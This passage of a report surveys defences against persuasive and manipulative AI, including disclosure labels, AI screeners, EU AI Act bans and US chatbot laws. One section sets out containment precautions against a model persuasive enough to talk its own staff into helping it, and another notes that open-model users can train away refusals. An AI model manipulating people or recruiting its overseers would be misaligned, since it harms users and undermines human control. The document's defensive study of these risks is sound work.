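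A third possibility is to limit the speed and length of a model's replies. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI to human speed and length, it lost roughly 30% of its persuasive effect but still matched the coached debaters. The limit would also inconvenience ordinary users, since someone asking about mortgages would wait a minute and a half for a few sentences. A developer could apply it only when the model argues for one side of a dispute, if software could reliably detect this.

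None of these measures restricts someone who runs their own copy of an open model. They can rewrite its instructions or train away its refusals, as Dalmiere and colleagues did, and the developer can't take the copy back. Limits built into commercial models therefore protect people from their own assistants much better than from a fraudster or a foreign intelligence agency.

### Labels that disclose an AI

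In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. Support rose by 9.7 points on average. Of those told that the author was an AI, 94.6% believed it, but the label made no significant difference to their opinions, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they would share it. Compared with no label, the AI label probably changed opinions by less than 2 points in either direction. Older people were a partial exception, responding less favourably to a message labelled as AI-written than to one credited to a human expert.

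Some earlier studies suggested otherwise. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. But people may rate an argument lower because of its source and still be persuaded by it.

Labels do no better in live conversation. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The researchers varied only what appeared on the screen around the chat.

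| What participants saw | Average change in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| A label saying the content was AI-generated | 13.1 |
| The label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

Nearly everyone in all three groups knew they were talking to an AI, so the label told them nothing new. That can't be the whole explanation, because in the American study only 31% of the people who saw an unlabelled message thought an AI had written it. Gallegos and colleagues suggest the factual, logical style of AI-written messages makes them credible whoever readers think wrote them.

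A card disclosing the aim halved the effect. People who saw it argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. The card also revealed the method and an order to conceal the aim, so the experiment can't show which part mattered. The card's effect may wear off as people see more such cards. A dishonest campaign could misstate its aim, so the researchers want these disclosures to be legally binding and open to audit. A general assistant that slowly makes its users reliant on it may have no such aim in its instructions to disclose.

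### Reflection and opposing arguments

An app could ask people to write down their own view before it shows them an answer, or to give one reason against what they have just read. The best evidence for such prompts is indirect. Tomaino's participants argued back more once they had a reason to. But people will click past a prompt that interrupts them often.

Showing people opposing arguments addresses a different problem, which is that a persuader can leave out facts. An opponent has every reason to supply them. In the conspiracy experiments, corrections more than undid the damage, but they came with a warning and rebutted specific false claims, so an ordinary counterargument might do less. Someone also has to choose the opposing arguments. On a settled question, such as whether vaccines cause autism, giving both sides equal space would mislead people.

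### An AI that screens other AIs

A more ambitious proposal is to give everyone a personal AI that reads incoming messages, flags manipulation and adds missing facts. It could check claims as fast as a persuader makes them, which a person can't. A version for philosophical questions would help people find errors in their own reasoning, so that nobody could talk them out of their values with a clever argument. But there is not yet an agreed account of good philosophical reasoning to build it on.

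Even a fairly accurate screener would make many mistakes. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 messages someone receives are manipulative, and the screener catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It would flag 36 manipulative messages and 48 honest ones. If it deleted every flagged message, the user would lose more honest messages than manipulative ones, and if it only attached warnings, the user might learn to ignore them. The text could also sway the screener, as it can sway a model that acts as a judge.

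A screener could replace one dependence with another. Whoever controls it would influence everything its user reads, which is more power than any single persuader has, and its owner could profit from making the user feel unsafe without it. But people already rely on spam filters without losing much agency, because they can open the spam folder, see what the filter removed and switch to another. A screener that added notes to messages instead of hiding them, and that came from a different company than the user's main assistant, would be closer to delegating a task than to giving up agency. A user could also run an open model as a screener that no company could secretly alter, although with any screener the user would still have to check what it filtered now and then.

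### Practice, exit and decisions kept for people

People can get better at checking AI, as Shaw and Nave's participants did when they received rewards and immediate feedback. Most jobs don't provide feedback that quickly, but an employer could create some opportunities for it, for example by having staff decide one case in twenty before they see the AI's answer. That would keep staff in practice and show how often they and the AI disagree. But the exercise takes time, and a firm under pressure may drop it first.

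Being able to leave a supplier limits what it can demand, as in the example of the import firm. Leaving is easier if people can take their records with them. Moving at least some records is technically simple, since participants in the basic income study could bring their preferences over from another assistant. But switching doesn't restore a lost skill, and it may not help if every supplier profits from reliance in the same way.

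Institutions can also reserve some decisions for people. *The Battle for Autonomy in the Age of Illusions*, an opinion piece, accepts that software can pay a predictable utility bill. It describes choosing a book, comparing options and noticing one's own mistakes as small acts of agency, and warns that removing all friction may deprive people of the practice they need to exercise judgement. The piece offers no data, but the warning fits the experiments in which students and programmers did worse once they no longer had AI help.

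Reserving a decision for a person protects little if that person only signs what the AI recommends. An official who approves all of 1,000 recommendations may be working with an excellent system or may have stopped reading. A manager could check whether the official is still reading by including a few cases with known errors. The official also needs enough time to examine each case and a manager who will accept a refusal.

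### Defences against much stronger persuasion

These protections assume that people can resist a persuader if they have some help. A few writers on AI safety have sketched precautions for a model that might be too persuasive to resist even with help, starting with the staff of the company that trains it. Only a small group would talk to a new model. They would work in pairs, take long breaks, and have no access to the computers that run the model, so anyone it persuaded could do little to help it. They would use text before voice or video. A weaker model could paraphrase each reply to remove wording chosen for its effect on a particular reader, or the company could restrict the stronger model to output such as mathematical proofs.

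These ideas are untested, and testing them is difficult without a superhuman persuader. Researchers could have a strong model try to persuade a weaker one that stands in for a person, but the strong model might find tricks that work only on models. The precautions also assume that persuasion takes time. If a few sentences were enough, the first person to read them would already be at risk, though it would still help if that person couldn't release the model. Paraphrasing the model's output would remove clever wording but not a clever argument. Precautions that depend on keeping people away from a model stop working when the company releases it to millions of customers.

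### What European law bans

The EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use, in the words quoted by Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort behaviour. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains what has to be true for the ban to apply:

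1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system in the EU.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour substantially, or have that effect, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.
5. There is a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm.

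Nobody has to prove that the company intended to manipulate anyone, which suits AI, where intent is so hard to establish. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and regulators should consider how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed. A chatbot that invented a deadline to rush a pensioner into a ruinous investment would probably meet all five conditions. The assistant that secretly argued about basic income would be a much harder case, because it barely changed opinions and nobody could point to a significant harm.

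The ban does not cover lawful persuasion, including emotional appeals that are open and accurate. The official examples of systems unlikely to cause significant harm include AI companions designed to make users more engaged without manipulating or deceiving them, according to *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox. So people could become very dependent on an honest assistant without its maker breaking the ban.

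The ban took effect in February 2025, but authorities could enforce it only from 2 August 2026. Since that day, chatbots have also had to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's AI Office handles systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and those within very large platforms, while national authorities handle most others. The Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* puts the maximum fine for prohibited practices at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. People can also complain to the authorities or go directly to court.

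There is little experience of enforcement yet. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), published in May, found that most member states consulted saw no need to change the list of bans, partly because they had no practical cases to judge it by. The Commission promised to keep monitoring AI companions and addictive design. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests to model developers on 24 August 2026. The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic described in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) were about safety incidents rather than manipulation. It is still unclear how much harm counts as "significant" when a chatbot changes someone's mind.

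### Chatbot laws in America

American states have concentrated on companion chatbots and children. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires a clear notice wherever a reasonable person might mistake a companion chatbot for a human, and lets individuals sue for at least $1,000, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. The bill's text, the California Legislature's *CA SB243*, also requires that users known to be minors get a reminder at least every three hours to take a break. The reminder may interrupt long sessions, but 15-minute conversations were enough to change opinions in experiments.

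New York has gone further with a law, signed on 28 October 2026, that bans a dozen "unsafe" features in companion chatbots for under-18s (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The state's attorney general can sue for damages or to have a chatbot shut down. The banned features include claiming to be human, implying a personal relationship with the user, making emotional appeals, and "flattery or sycophancy", according to bill text from the New York State Senate. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires companies to check users' ages (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). It addresses how chatbots create attachment more directly than a label does, but it doesn't protect adults. They may get some protection from general consumer law, under which eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, accusing it of harming children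 and deceiving adults.

### Speech and useful advice

Limits on persuasion can also stop people from hearing good arguments and getting good advice. The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version of the New York bill would cover homework tutors, accessibility tools, coding assistants and customer service bots, and would forbid standard, beneficial behaviour. The concern about forbidding beneficial behaviour is reasonable even for a narrower law. A tutor that tells a discouraged pupil "your opening paragraph is excellent" may be flattering her or teaching her what works, and a regulator would have to know how good the paragraph was to tell the difference.

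Letting a government punish manipulative arguments also carries a political danger, because it may be tempted to find them mostly among its opponents. Adults have an interest in hearing a strong case for a view they reject, and some of the best results in this field come from chatbots that talked people out of conspiracy theories. A general limit on how persuasive a chatbot may be would make those conversations less effective too.

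The objection is much weaker against rules on deception and hidden aims, because a campaign that has to disclose its purpose can still make any argument it likes. In the British experiment, however, disclosure also made people think worse of the campaign's methods and favour stronger penalties against it. A health service that used a chatbot to encourage vaccination might meet the same suspicion. But the people who learned the aim still moved by 6.3 points, so they were still open to the campaign's arguments.

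The EU's ban requires proof of significant harm, so it leaves most persuasion alone, which protects speech and ordinary advice. The same requirement makes it a poor defence against a gradual loss of agency, in which each answer is helpful and no single conversation does serious damage. A law that covered this gradual loss would have to distinguish people who rely on an assistant because it has weakened their judgement from people who rely on one because it is usually right. A regulator might see a long record of satisfied users in both cases.
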